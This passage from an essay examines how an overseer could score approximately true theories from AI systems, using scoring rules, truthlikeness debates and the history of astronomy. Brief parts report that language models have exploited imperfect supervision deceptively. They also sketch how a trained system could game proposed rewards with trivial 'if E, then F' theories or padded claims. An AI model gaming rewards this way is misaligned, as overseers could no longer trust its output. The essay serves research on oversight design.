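# Rewarding approximately true world models without a ground truth to check them against

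## The problem of scoring a theory that is useful but false

Newtonian mechanics, the account of motion and gravity that Isaac Newton published in 1687, is false. It gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong and fails badly for objects moving near the speed of light. Physicists have had better theories since the early twentieth century, in relativity and quantum mechanics. Engineers still use Newtonian mechanics to design bridges and steer spacecraft because its errors there are too small to matter. If an AI system that had seen only records of moving bodies came up with Newton's laws by itself, any sensible trainer would want to reward it.

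It is less clear what the reward would be for. One candidate is the probability that the theory is true. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the credence that a reasoner should have in a theory N after seeing evidence E:

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Physicists know that Newtonian mechanics is not strictly true, so its prior probability P(N) is zero, and Bayes' theorem then gives it a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence E. No number of stones landing exactly where Newton's laws predict can raise that probability. Newtonian mechanics therefore gets the same score as the theory that angels push the planets along. Some Bayesians refuse to give any empirical claim a credence of exactly zero, but a vanishingly small credence would still reward the theory very little.

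The theories that succeeded Newton's would score no better. Barrett (2008) sees good reason to think that quantum mechanics and special relativity, taken together and literally, are false. In *Closing the Loop*, Smith quotes the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, who held that every physical law is approximate and so, for a strict logician, neither true nor false. On this view, a reward for strict truth alone would give no credit to any law of physics.

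### Reward when nobody has the answer

A world model here means a theory or learned system that describes how some part of the world behaves and so predicts what it will do. Newton's laws and a neural network that forecasts the weather are both examples. The overseer is the person, institution or AI system that scores the model. In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, the overseer scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. What the system learns therefore depends on what the score actually measures, which may differ from what its designers intended.

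The method works best when the scorer can easily get the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. Mathematical proof is close to ideal, because a proof-checking program can test whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, then return a pass or a fail. The overseer doesn't need to understand the proof or know how to find one. Code is nearly as convenient, since a test suite shows whether a program gives the right outputs on the cases it covers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* attributes part of the success of coding agents to this ease of checking, and contrasts coding with conceptual clarification, where an overseer may struggle to tell a clarifying answer from a merely satisfying one.

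A theory of the economy might predict what a rise in interest rates will do to unemployment over three years. That prediction is hard to check because the result comes late and only once, many other things will have changed in the meantime, and nobody observes the same economy without the rise. A theory of how a neural network works is easier to test in one respect, because the overseer can read every number inside the network and rerun it at will to check predictions about its outputs. But if the theory explains those outputs by a group of units that detects sarcasm, the overseer has no answer key showing what the units are for.

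One way around the shortage of ground truth is to build worlds in which the answers exist. *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an oversight assistant on world models written as Python programs, where running the program supplies the ground truth. The training data is then always correct about the program, but running the program doesn't show whether it resembles the economy.

Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging work that the overseer could not produce or directly check. A central difficulty, according to Lang and Forré (2025) in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, is that evaluators may form false beliefs about what an AI system did in a complex task and so give unreliable feedback. Training can make this worse by rewarding theories that look right, whether or not they are. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that language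 models have exploited evaluation schemes that rely on imperfect supervision, with deceptive results.

### The log score

Statisticians grade probability forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas applied once the outcome is known. One of these, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

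The table shows three reports a forecaster might make when their real credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8. It gives the log score for each report, using natural logarithms, and the average score the forecaster should expect from it.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
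| 0.95 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.64 |

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster, whatever its credences, expects the best score from reporting them honestly. This matters for training because an overseer using an improper rule would reward the system for misreporting what it believes.

Without any allowance for error, Newton's laws predict one exact number for each measurement and so assign probability zero to every other number. A single reading that differs from the prediction, even in the tenth decimal place, makes the log score minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. To get a usable score, somebody has to add a margin of error to the theory, and the score then depends on that margin as well as on the laws.

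### Two questions and four targets

Rewarding a false theory for being nearly right requires defining what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, and explaining how an overseer could tell which is closer without knowing the truth.

Verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, is how near a possibly false theory comes to the whole truth about a question. Philosophers have been proposing and rejecting formal definitions of it since the 1960s. But even a perfect definition might not let an overseer score a theory. If verisimilitude were measured by the average gap between a theory's values and the true values, the overseer of an economic theory still could not compute it, because they do not know the true values. Barrett proposes to understand approximate truth by how a theory's descriptions nest within those of later theories. Newtonian mechanics does well by that standard because its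 equations follow from relativity at low speeds, but an overseer in 1800 could not have applied the standard because relativity had not yet been developed.

How to score a theory also depends on what the overseer wants. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* notes that "truth" as a goal for AI might mean predictive power, agreement with some fundamental reality, or survival of attempts at falsification. When scoring theories, it helps to distinguish four targets: accurate prediction, closeness to the truth, usefulness for decisions, and honesty about where the theory fails.

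Theories that predict well are usually also closer to the truth, so the two qualities are easy to confuse. A tide table fitted to a century of readings from one harbour may predict high water there to within minutes without representing the Moon at all. A physical theory in which the Moon's gravity raises the tides, but with a poor estimate of friction on the sea bed, may predict less accurately at that harbour while being much nearer the truth about tides. The table would then score higher for accuracy at the harbour, even though it is useless on a coast with no records.

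A theory's usefulness depends on who is using it and what they are deciding. A flat Earth is the right model for laying out a garden. General relativity is closer to the truth than Newtonian mechanics, but an engineer who used it to calculate the load on a bridge would do far more work to get practically the same number. A theory can also be accurate on average but lead to bad decisions, if its few large errors fall on the cases where someone has to act.

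Candour means being honest about how wrong a theory may be and under what conditions. A theory's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its errors stay below a stated size. Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, falls short of the relativistic value by less than 1% for any body slower than about 42,000 kilometres per second, or about 14% of the speed of light. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it falls short by more than half. An AI system that provided these figures with Newton's laws would help its overseer more than one that provided only the laws. But candour alone is easy to achieve, because an AI system can offer a worthless theory and still be perfectly candid if it warns that the theory may be wrong by any amount.

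### Ngo's case for degrees of truth

If strict truth is the wrong thing to score, perhaps truth should come in degrees. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues for this in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). He criticizes Bayesian epistemology, the view that an ideal reasoner assigns credences to propositions, keeps those credences consistent with the laws of probability, and updates them on evidence by Bayes' rule. Ngo objects to the more basic assumption that each proposition is simply true or false, whereas many critics object to the credences or the updating.

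Much of what people say is not simply true or false. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" is true as an approximation but false as an exact measurement. Whether a thing is "large" depends on what it is compared with. Ngo suggests that such claims have truth values between true and false, but puts more weight on a further step, using models instead of propositions as the main unit of reasoning about the world.

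Degrees of truth do not pass from premises to conclusions the way plain truth does. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that a sphere's surface keeps a constant distance from its centre. Together these claims imply that a mountaintop is no further from the Earth's centre than a beach, which is absurd. Ngo therefore separates two kinds of claim. Claims within a model are precise, such as the claim that all surface points in the spherical model are equally far from the centre. Claims about how a model relates to the world come in degrees and concern the model as a whole. The spherical model is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it works well for astronomy but badly for choosing where to ski. Ngo likewise ranks general relativity above Newtonian mechanics, Newton above Aristotle, and Aristotle above animism, without calling any of them true.

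On this view, the Bayesian method is correct in the special case where someone has already written down all the relevant hypotheses and just one of them is exactly true. Statisticians call a set of models misspecified when none of them is true, as is the case for the known theories of physics. Ngo adds that most scientific work goes into constructing models, and that Bayes' rule gives almost no guidance on how to do this.

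Ngo's 2024 essay gives an overseer a reason to want a graded score, but Ngo concedes that it doesn't define degrees of truth. The obvious candidate from machine learning is a model's loss, its average error on a body of data, but loss depends heavily on which data one picks. Ngo thought the most promising lead was perhaps a kind of market where each theory is used to place bets and its earnings measure its truth. A later post developed this idea further.

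### The Bayesian reply

The most popular comment under Ngo's essay came from John Wentworth, another AI researcher, who agreed that the problems were real but thought the remedy was a step in the wrong direction. He argued that if the store is not exactly 500 metres away, we should ask "to within what approximation?" The answer is an error in metres, and a score for partial truth between 0 and 1 loses this information. A commenter named Archimedes applied the same approach to the Earth, replacing "is it a sphere?" with questions such as whether every point on the surface lies within some stated fraction of a given radius. A post on Econlib gives the everyday example of a farmer who says the town is five miles away when the distance is 4.93 miles. According to the post, the farmer is not lying, because an ordinary statement is true when the world lies within a range under normal conditions.

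The claim that Newtonian mechanics is accurate to within a given error in a given domain is either true or false, and we can use evidence to assign it a probability. For example, the claim that the Newtonian momentum formula is accurate to within 1% at speeds up to 42,000 kilometres per second has a probability close to one. The zero probability at the start of the puzzle applied to a different claim, that Newton's laws hold exactly and everywhere, which engineers don't need to be true.

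Writing the tolerance into a claim also answers Ngo's objection to Bayesians who treat vagueness as a sort of uncertainty. If they give "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8, the laws of probability require a credence of at least 0.8 in the absurd conclusion that there are no mountains. This objection works against a credence in that loose sentence, but not against a credence in the claim that the Earth's surface everywhere lies within half a percent of 6,371 kilometres from the centre. That claim implies that the distances are nearly equal, which leaves room for the Himalayas.

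Mark Xu, also in the discussion, suggested turning the tolerance into a score by adding random noise to a model's predictions. The amount of noise that gives the best score would measure how far the model is from true. For example, if the store turns out to be 520 metres away and the prediction of 500 metres is spread into a bell curve, a standard deviation of 5 metres gives a log score of about −10.5, because 520 lies far out in the tail. A standard deviation of 200 metres gives −6.2, because the forecast is too spread out. The best choice is 20 metres, the size of the error, which gives −4.4. Xu remarked that Newtonian mechanics comes with this kind of information, since its predictions need more noise the faster things move.

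This seems to me mostly right as an answer to the puzzle about probability zero, but it leaves work undone.

Somebody has to choose how much error to tolerate. Ngo's answer to Wentworth was that an error of ten kilometres in the distance to the store is clearly too much and an error of one metre is clearly fine, but no fact about the speaker determines where the line between them falls. An overseer can deal with this by announcing a tolerance in advance. Ngo made a deeper point in answer to Archimedes, which is that a sphere and an ellipsoid are both wrong about the Earth in different ways, and scientists mostly work out the consequences of such models in order to build a third that combines their merits. A list of error bounds does not show which of two wrong models is better to build on.

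A more technical difficulty arises when a hypothesis is called "approximately true" without a figure for how close to the truth it is. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, grants that "this hypothesis is approximately true" can have an ordinary probability. But Bayes' theorem also needs the probability of the data given that proposition, and knowing that a hypothesis is approximately true, unlike knowing that it is exactly true, does not determine how probable any particular measurement is. Physicists also use both the liquid-drop model and the shell model of the atomic nucleus, which contradict each other but may both be approximately true. A reasoner therefore cannot treat "approximately true" as applying to only one of them and split a total probability of one between the two.

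Vassend addresses this problem by interpreting a hypothesis's probability as the chance that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. Newtonian mechanics then scores near one against Aristotle's physics and near zero against Einstein's, so its reward depends on which hypotheses it is compared with. When Jesse Clifton raised this interpretation in the discussion, Ngo objected that the second-best hypothesis might score arbitrarily badly under it, however good it was.

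The error-bound reply also assumes that somebody knows where the errors begin. In 1850, every body whose motion astronomers had measured moved far slower than 42,000 kilometres per second. An overseer who asked for a domain of validity then could have received a well-supported accuracy figure for the speeds astronomers had observed. The false claim "accurate to within 1% at any speed" would have looked like a modest extension of the same record.

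## Ptolemy, Copernicus, Newton and Einstein: how astronomers ranked false theories

Astronomers before 1850 had often been in the same position as an overseer that year, who could not have seen where Newton's errors began. For two thousand years they chose between theories that were all false, usually long before anyone made the observation that could settle the choice. Physicists now know which of those theories were closer to the truth, and historians know roughly what evidence astronomers had at each date. Anyone proposing a way to score theories can therefore test it on the evidence from 1600 or 1870 and see which theory it would have rewarded.

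### Three arrangements of the planets

Planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but each one periodically stops, moves backwards for some weeks and then resumes its eastward drift. Claudius Ptolemy, working in Alexandria in the second century AD, put a motionless Earth at the centre. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. The planet seems to move backwards when it passes along the inner side of its epicycle. Ptolemy also made the epicycle's centre speed up and slow down, so that its motion looks steady only from an off-centre point, the equant.

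In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus made the Earth one of several planets circling the Sun. This explained the backward runs as an effect of perspective, because Mars appears to reverse whenever the faster Earth overtakes it. Copernicus's theory was false too, since he built the planets' paths from circles and they move in ellipses. Later in the century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles a stationary Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. Given the same circles, Tycho's arrangement puts the Sun, Earth and planets in the same relative positions as Copernicus's at every moment, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching the planets alone.

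### Accuracy and the number of circles

The worst errors in printed predictions of the planets' positions were about the same size before and after Copernicus. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich showed this in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), where he used a computer to work out where the planets had really been in the sixteenth century and compared those positions with the predictions printed at the time. Tables in the Ptolemaic tradition sometimes put Mars 5 degrees from its true place, ten times the width of the full Moon, and Copernican tables were still nearly 5 degrees out in 1625. Some popular accounts describe a larger difference in accuracy. In some, Copernicus won because his theory was simpler and more accurate, and in others his theory won even though it predicted worse than Ptolemy's.

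Between 1564 and 1601, Tycho himself checked his observations against predictions from both theories. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* lists the results from his notebooks. The table below shows how often each theory came closer to his observations. Longitude is a body's position along the Sun's yearly path through the stars, and latitude is its distance above or below that path.

| Quantity | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
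|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 30 | 116 | 2 |
| Longitude of Mercury and Venus | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| Longitude of the Moon | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Longitude of the Sun | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| All latitudes | 118 | 76 | 4 |
| Total | 240 | 248 | 11 |

Copernicus wins the whole contest by only 248 to 240, but without the latitudes he wins by 172 to 122. The size of the margins can also favor him. On Saturn's longitude, Copernicus was typically closer by two degrees when he won, while Ptolemy was typically closer by a twentieth of a degree when he won. Inference concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer Copernicus. That seems right for the longitudes of the outer planets, but the closer prediction could still be a bad one. On 10 August 1593 Copernicus beat Ptolemy on Mars while missing by more than 4 degrees, so the notebooks are compatible with Gingerich's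 finding about the worst errors.

Some of Copernicus's advantage may have come from his newer observations rather than from his theory that the Earth moves. Gingerich found that the medieval tables used almost all of Ptolemy's original parameters, which were 1,400 years old by then. A score for accuracy rewards the fitted parameters along with the theory.

Copernicus's system was not simpler either, if one counts circles. For motion in longitude, Gingerich counts 18 in Copernicus and 15 in Ptolemy. Gingerich also recalculated the thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables and found a single epicycle for each outer planet. The three centuries of daily positions he generated from them closely matched those printed by the leading table-maker of the early 1500s. The familiar story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system was near collapse is a myth. Copernicus needed extra circles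 because he rejected the equant. Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* notes that with equants his system would have needed fewer epicycles than Ptolemy's.

### What followed without extra assumptions

Copernicus's system was much better than Ptolemy's for working out the planets' relative distances, because astronomers could calculate the relative sizes of all the orbits from observations. In Ptolemy's system, they could enlarge or shrink the whole apparatus for one planet without changing any predicted direction in the sky, so observations couldn't determine its distance. Venus, for example, never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. If it circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, its distance from the Sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, times the Earth's. Gingerich regards this linking of the orbits as a profound simplification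 and thinks it is what attracted Copernicus, who had no new observations that called for a moving Earth.

Johannes Kepler needed those relative distances to find the law he published in 1619, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Ngo complained that error bounds do not show which of two wrong models is better to build on. Here the better one was Copernicus's, because it tied its parts together, although it predicted positions only slightly better than Ptolemy's.

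Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, turns this kind of advantage into a test that an astronomer could have applied in 1543. Take the core claims of a theory, without the detailed settings. An observed fact F strongly supports that core if three conditions hold:

- F follows from the core together with some other observed facts E.
- F does not follow from the core alone.
- E and F are logically independent of each other.

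Mars, Jupiter and Saturn always appear to move backwards when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Observers sometimes see each of these planets at a right angle to the Sun, which in Copernicus's system can happen only if the planet's orbit lies outside the Earth's. The Earth must then overtake the planet by passing between it and the Sun. The planet appears to move backwards as the Earth overtakes it, and is then opposite the Sun. Ptolemy's system gets the timing right only because he matched each outer planet's motion on its epicycle to the Sun's motion. Crupi lists nine long-known facts that follow from Copernicus's core in this way but not from Ptolemy's.

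The test is less convincing against Tycho. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a variety of Ptolemy's, with the same loose core in which planets move round the Earth on a few combined circles. But a scorer could just as well define Tycho's core as the planets circling the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The same nine facts then follow, because the relative motions are the same as in Copernicus's system. So the result depends on where the scorer separates core from detail.

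Crupi raises the further difficulty that Greek astronomers already knew these facts in the third century BC, when Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. On the usual account, hardly anyone followed him, though Crupi favours a minority view that later Greek astronomers did take up the idea. If the usual account is right, either the test is wrong or the Greeks were, which is a reason not to judge a score by whether it agrees with what astronomers accepted at a given date.

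### Venus in 1610 and the stars in 1838

The telescope gave astronomers the first observation that clearly ruled out one of the three systems, Ptolemy's. In his system, Venus always lies between the Earth and the Sun, where its sunlit side faces mostly away from us, so it should never look full. If Venus circles the Sun, it should show all the phases the Moon does. In December 1610 Galileo reported that over three months he had watched Venus change from a small round disc to a half disc and then start to become a crescent.

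Many books say that Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus. Rosen (1965), in *Copernicus on the Phases and the Light of the Planets*, traced the story to lectures that the Oxford astronomer John Keill published in 1718, and found nothing in Copernicus to support it. Copernicus mentioned phases only when describing a dispute between two schools that both put the Earth at the centre. His theory did imply the prediction, and Galileo's former pupil Benedetto Castelli drew it in a letter of 5 December 1610. Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system, so the phases did not help decide between Tycho and Copernicus.

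If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody at the time could detect this shift, and that counted against Copernicus. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel first measured it in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus's book. It was about a third of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), far too small for naked-eye observers, who could measure to about 60 arcseconds.

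A strict rule of rejecting any theory that fails a test would have ruled out the moving Earth for those three centuries. According to Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus*, no more than a dozen serious astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves by 1600, and doubters had good scientific reasons for long after that. But by 1838 the question had been settled for generations. The Earth fits Kepler's law as one planet among others, which would be a coincidence if the Sun went round the Earth. In Newton's mechanics, a heavy Sun cannot circle a light Earth. In 1729 James Bradley reported a different yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth's speed. This was direct evidence of the Earth's motion a century before Bessel.

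### An unseen planet, twice

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path calculated from Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. George Airy, the head of the Greenwich observatory, praised Le Verrier for telling observers so firmly where to look.

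Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, creeps forward. In 1859 he used records of Mercury crossing the Sun's disc between 1697 and 1848 to show that the perihelion was advancing by 38 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predicted. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. Astronomers again suspected a hidden planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. They named it Vulcan but never found it. Others proposed dust near the Sun, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury* reports that observers searched for it and found none. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the extra 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting anything.

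Astronomers proposed both Neptune and Vulcan as new bodies that would save Newton's laws. A score that penalized every added assumption would have penalized Le Verrier's Neptune proposal just before the planet was found, while one that gave such assumptions full credit would have kept rewarding Vulcan until 1915. Nothing in the logic of the two proposals showed which would work. But a score could have credited Le Verrier's Neptune proposal in advance for specifying where to point the telescope, so that a search could quickly confirm it or count against it.

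### How large was Newton's error?

Mercury's perihelion advances by about 574 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. According to *Relativistic implications of solar astrometry* (2011), Newton's laws account for 531.5 of these, nearly all from the pull of Venus, Jupiter and the Earth. The remaining 43 or so are the error in Newton's prediction, which can be large or small depending on what it is divided by.

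| Quantity that Newton's laws should predict, per century | Size in arcseconds | Share that Newton's laws miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advance left over after the pull of the planets | 43 | 100% |
| Advance of the perihelion against the stars | about 575 | 7.5% |
| Advance of the perihelion as seen from the Earth | about 5,600 | 0.8% |
| Total angle that Mercury travels round the Sun | about 538 million | 0.000008% |

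The third figure is larger than the second mainly because the Earth's axis slowly wobbles, which adds about 5,000 arcseconds to what an observer on Earth records. The fourth is 415.2 orbits multiplied by the 1,296,000 arcseconds in a circle. Relative to that total, Newton's error is 8 parts in 100 million. Koberlein, in *Small Changes*, expresses this error as a delay of about half a second in Mercury reaching perihelion on each 88-day orbit.

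All four percentages describe the same failure. A navigator would look at the last row and keep using Newton, while a physicist looking for a better theory would look at the first, which contained the information about the next theory. For log scores, it also matters how large the error is relative to the precision of the measurement. The modern uncertainty in the perihelion's advance is about 0.65 arcseconds, and the error is about 66 times that.

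Einstein's figure comes from a short formula. Per orbit, the extra advance in radians is

6πGM / (c²p)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and p a length set by the size and shape of the orbit. GM/c² for the Sun is about 1.48 kilometres, and p for Mercury is about 55.5 million kilometres. The formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits bring that to 43. Physicists knew every quantity in the formula from other measurements. Someone defending Vulcan, by contrast, could choose the planet's mass and orbit to fit the anomaly.

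### Newton's law as a limit of relativity

General relativity also explains why Newton's laws worked so well. In Einstein's theory, a falling body follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime. The curvature comes from the metric, a set of numbers at each point that turns differences in coordinates into lengths and times. Newton's law follows in three steps.

First, suppose that the body moves much more slowly than light. The terms in its equation of motion that contain its velocity are then tiny, and only the part of the metric that governs time matters. Next, suppose that gravity is weak and steady, so that this part of the metric differs from its value in empty space by a small amount h. The equation of motion shrinks to

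acceleration = ½c² × (rate of change of h with position)

Under the same conditions, Einstein's equation for how matter curves spacetime gives h = 2GM/(rc²) at a distance r from a mass M. The rate of change of h with r is −2GM/(r²c²), so the acceleration is −GM/r², which is Newton's inverse-square law. The minus sign means the pull is inwards.

The dropped terms have sizes of roughly v²/c² and GM/(rc²), where v is the body's speed. For Mercury, both are about 2.5 parts in 100 million. The relativistic advance is three times the second term, apart from a correction for the orbit's shape, which gives the 8 parts in 100 million. Relativity thus provides the domain of validity for Newton's laws that the overseer of 1850 lacked. Near the surface of a neutron star, GM/(rc²) is around 0.2 and Newton's laws are no longer a good approximation.

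In this limit, relativity predicts almost the same orbits, tides and falling stones as Newton's theory, but it describes the world differently. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly across empty space, and time runs at the same rate everywhere. Relativity has no such force, changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, and clocks run slower near heavy bodies. Some of Newton's predictions also fail when a condition of the limit is not met. For example, light moves too fast for the limit to apply, and a Newtonian calculation of how far the Sun bends it gives only half the right answer.

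An overseer can use this relation between theories without knowing the truth. In 1915, before any new observations, a competent physicist could check that Einstein's equations reproduced Newton's results wherever astronomers had already confirmed them. Barrett grades the approximate truth of the older theory by its place inside the newer one. An overseer can use the same derivation to test whether the newer theory has kept what the older one got right.

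### Lakatos on progress and degeneration

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos wanted a rule that would explain why astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory even though it failed to predict Mercury's orbit exactly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core that its members refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. It also has a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, such as a list of the planets and their masses, which scientists need to draw any predictions about the night sky from the core. When a prediction fails, they change the belt and keep the core.

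A programme is progressive if each change to the belt predicts something new and unexpected, and if some of those predictions come true. It degenerates if its members only patch it to fit what others have already found. The prediction of Neptune met both conditions for progress. The prediction of Vulcan met only the first, because nothing ever confirmed it.

Lakatos's rule describes past programmes well but gives little help in judging a programme while it is under way. In 1870 the search for Vulcan looked just like a search for Neptune that had not yet succeeded. The rule sets no deadline for a programme to produce results, and some have taken very long. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers, although chlorine came out at about 35.5. His followers blamed impurities that nobody could remove. Nearly a century later chemists learned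 that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. Lakatos discusses Prout as an example of a programme that progressed through "an ocean of anomalies" in his main essay on the subject, which appears in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* and includes a part headed "the end of instant rationality".

By Lakatos's standard, Newtonian mechanics scores very highly in 1846. Its score for Mercury then falls slowly until 1915, while the same laws keep succeeding elsewhere. Lakatos gives no way to weigh that failure against those successes, so an overseer can use his standard to judge whether a theory is improving or declining, but not to give it a numerical score.

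### Patel's argument about verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models against proof checkers, test suites and similar checks. Some people expect AI to be especially good at science because experiments can check theories. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, uses the history of astronomy to argue the opposite. Checking a theory can take decades or centuries, the better theory may predict worse at first, and experiments rarely rule out every alternative. He concludes that it is hard to build a training loop for big conceptual breakthroughs. He also thinks a society of AI scientists would need stubborn members who keep unpopular research programmes alive, since nobody can tell in advance which will succeed.

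Three of Patel's historical claims need correcting. Tycho's notebooks show that Copernicus's predictions were as accurate as Ptolemy's or slightly better, not worse as Patel writes. Gingerich did not find the millennia of corrective epicycles that Patel says Ptolemy's model had gathered. The phases of Venus do follow from Copernicus's theory, but Patel's stronger claim, that the theory predicted them before Galileo saw them, does not hold. On balance, these corrections weaken Patel's argument, because a reward for accuracy would have favored Copernicus in 1600, though only slightly. His accounts of the long wait for parallax and the puzzle of Neptune and Vulcan need no correction.

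An overseer can check a theory against old observations instead of waiting for the decisive test. Crupi's nine facts were all on record in 1543. The Mercury anomaly had been on record for 56 years when Einstein explained it, so that part of general relativity could be checked immediately. Crupi compares this kind of support to cross-validation in statistics, in which a modeller fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. An overseer could similarly reward a theory for each old observation that follows from the theory and the other observations without a new adjustment.

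A trained system would be more likely than an astronomer to exploit that reward. Suppose a "theory" consists only of the sentence "if E, then F". F follows from the theory together with E but not from the theory alone, so all three of Crupi's conditions hold. Crupi acknowledges such trivial cases and reasonably sets them aside, because no astronomer proposed one. But a system rewarded for each connected pair of facts has an incentive to produce many of them. The overseer would also have to penalize the length of the core, so that a theory scores well only if it connects many facts with few claims. Even then, the reward could not have separated Copernicus from Tycho until astronomers had Kepler's laws, Newton's mechanics or better telescopes. So Patel is right that some conceptual choices have to wait, but wrong if he means that astronomers had almost nothing to score in the meantime.

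### What a score has to do

A score that could have guided astronomers through these choices would have to meet several demands:

- It uses only evidence available on the day.
- The overseer names the quantity and the tolerance beforehand, because Newton's error on Mercury can be anything from 8 parts in 100 million to 100%.
- Facts that follow from a theory's core earn more than facts that its user fitted by hand. Otherwise Copernicus gets about the same as Ptolemy.
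- An added assumption such as an unseen planet costs little at first if it says where to look, and more as searches fail.
- Two theories that fit the evidence equally well, as those of Copernicus and Tycho did in 1610, get nearly equal marks, and the overseer can revise the marks centuries later.
- Credit for predictions stays separate from credit for the picture behind them, so that losing force at a distance does not cost Newton his orbits.
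- Einstein ranks above Newton after 1915, and Newton still scores close to full marks for slow bodies in weak gravity.

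## A partly wrong weather report: defining closeness to the truth

An overseer needs a definition of closeness to the truth to rank Einstein above Newton and still give Newton credit. The philosopher Karl Popper made the first serious attempt at one in the early 1960s. Until then he had described scientific progress as the refutation of one theory after another, which makes the route from Ptolemy to Einstein look like a series of failures. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes a later passage in which Popper explains that he wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity may well be untrue but is still a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

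### Popper's definition

A theory entails a statement if the statement has to be true whenever the theory is. Popper compared theories by everything they entail. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if all of these hold:

- A entails every truth that B entails.
- B entails every falsehood that A entails.
- A entails some truth that B does not, or B entails some falsehood that A does not.

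Among true theories, this definition gives sensible results. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "it is hot and rainy" is closer to the truth than "it is hot". But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller, working independently, proved that under this definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two steps. Let A be a false theory, so that it entails at least one falsehood, f.

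1. Suppose A entails a truth t that B does not. Then A also entails "t and f", which is false because f is. B does not entail "t and f", since it would then entail t as well. So A entails a falsehood that B does not, which breaks the second condition.
2. Suppose B entails a falsehood g that A does not. Logicians count "if f then g" as true whenever f is false, so it is a truth here. B entails it, because B entails g. A does not entail it, because A entails f, and the two together would give g. So B entails a truth that A does not, which breaks the first condition.

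The third condition requires one of these two suppositions to hold, so A cannot be closer to the truth than B.

On a day that is hot, rainy and windy, one forecaster reports "cold, rainy, windy" and another "cold, dry, still". The first is right about two things and the second about none. Unlike the second report, the first entails the truth "it is rainy", but it also entails the falsehood "it is cold and rainy". Three factors allow eight kinds of weather, and every false complete report entails exactly 64 truths and 64 falsehoods, however wrong it is. A false theory also can't beat an empty truth such as "it is raining or it is not", which entails no falsehoods. By this standard, Newton's laws are no closer to the truth than Aristotle's physics, or than saying nothing.

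Popper then tried counting only the truths. This can rank false theories, but it ranks them by how much they claim. "There are nine planets, all of green cheese" counts as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because the extra claim adds true consequences, such as "there are eight planets or they are all of green cheese". An AI system trained on this score could raise its reward for any false theory by adding random claims.

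Two families of later definitions stay close to Popper's. Content approaches still measure closeness by how much a theory claims and whether it is true. They have trouble with near misses, since "ten planets" and "ten billion planets" score alike because both are false and about equally specific. Consequence approaches count only selected consequences of a theory. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner's 2010 version counts basic facts and "or" combinations of them, and it plausibly ranks "hot and dry" above "dry" and "dry" above "cold and dry". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), their ranking still puts every falsehood below every truth unless they add numerical weights. They also have to decide which facts are basic, which is the hardest problem in the debate.

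### Counting the wrong factors

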